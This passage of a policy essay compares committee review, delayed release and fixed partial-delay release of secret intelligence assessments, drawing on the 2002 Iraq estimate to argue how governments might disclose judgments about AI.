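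Legislative committees can already see secret material. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents beyond the first batch, but the White House refused to hand over the President's daily intelligence briefs. Committees are also slow and partisan. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* reports that the final parts of the investigation appeared only in 2008, when the senior Republican accused Democrats of "a partisan agenda". Members of Congress had received the secret estimate in 2002, but the committee's comparison of the secret and public versions did not reach the public until July 2004, more than a year after the invasion. For AI, a committee would be more useful if it compared the two versions every year, before anyone knew which judgments were wrong.

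Delayed release has the weakest record. The White House released parts of the 2002 estimate in July 2003, after the invasion. In June 2004 the CIA produced another version with almost everything blacked out, and nearly all the visible text was already public, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that seeks the release of government records. A fuller version appeared only in March 2015, in Business Insider's *Here's the full version of the CIA's 2002 intelligence assessment* (2015). Judgments about AI can be out of date within a year, so a twelve-year delay is far too long for them.

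A fixed delay of perhaps a year would work better, provided it applied only to some of the text. Instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous after ten years as on the first day, so a delay would not make them safe to release. Old probabilities, confidence levels and dissents are usually harmless, and readers could use them to check how well the analysts had done. Officials who knew that the public would soon read their words might write more cautiously or leave their doubts out of the written record. The Committee of Privy Counsellors similarly found that preparing a document for public debate in 2002 had strained the JIC's usual neutrality. Delayed release would reduce that strain, because the analysts would still be writing for ministers first.
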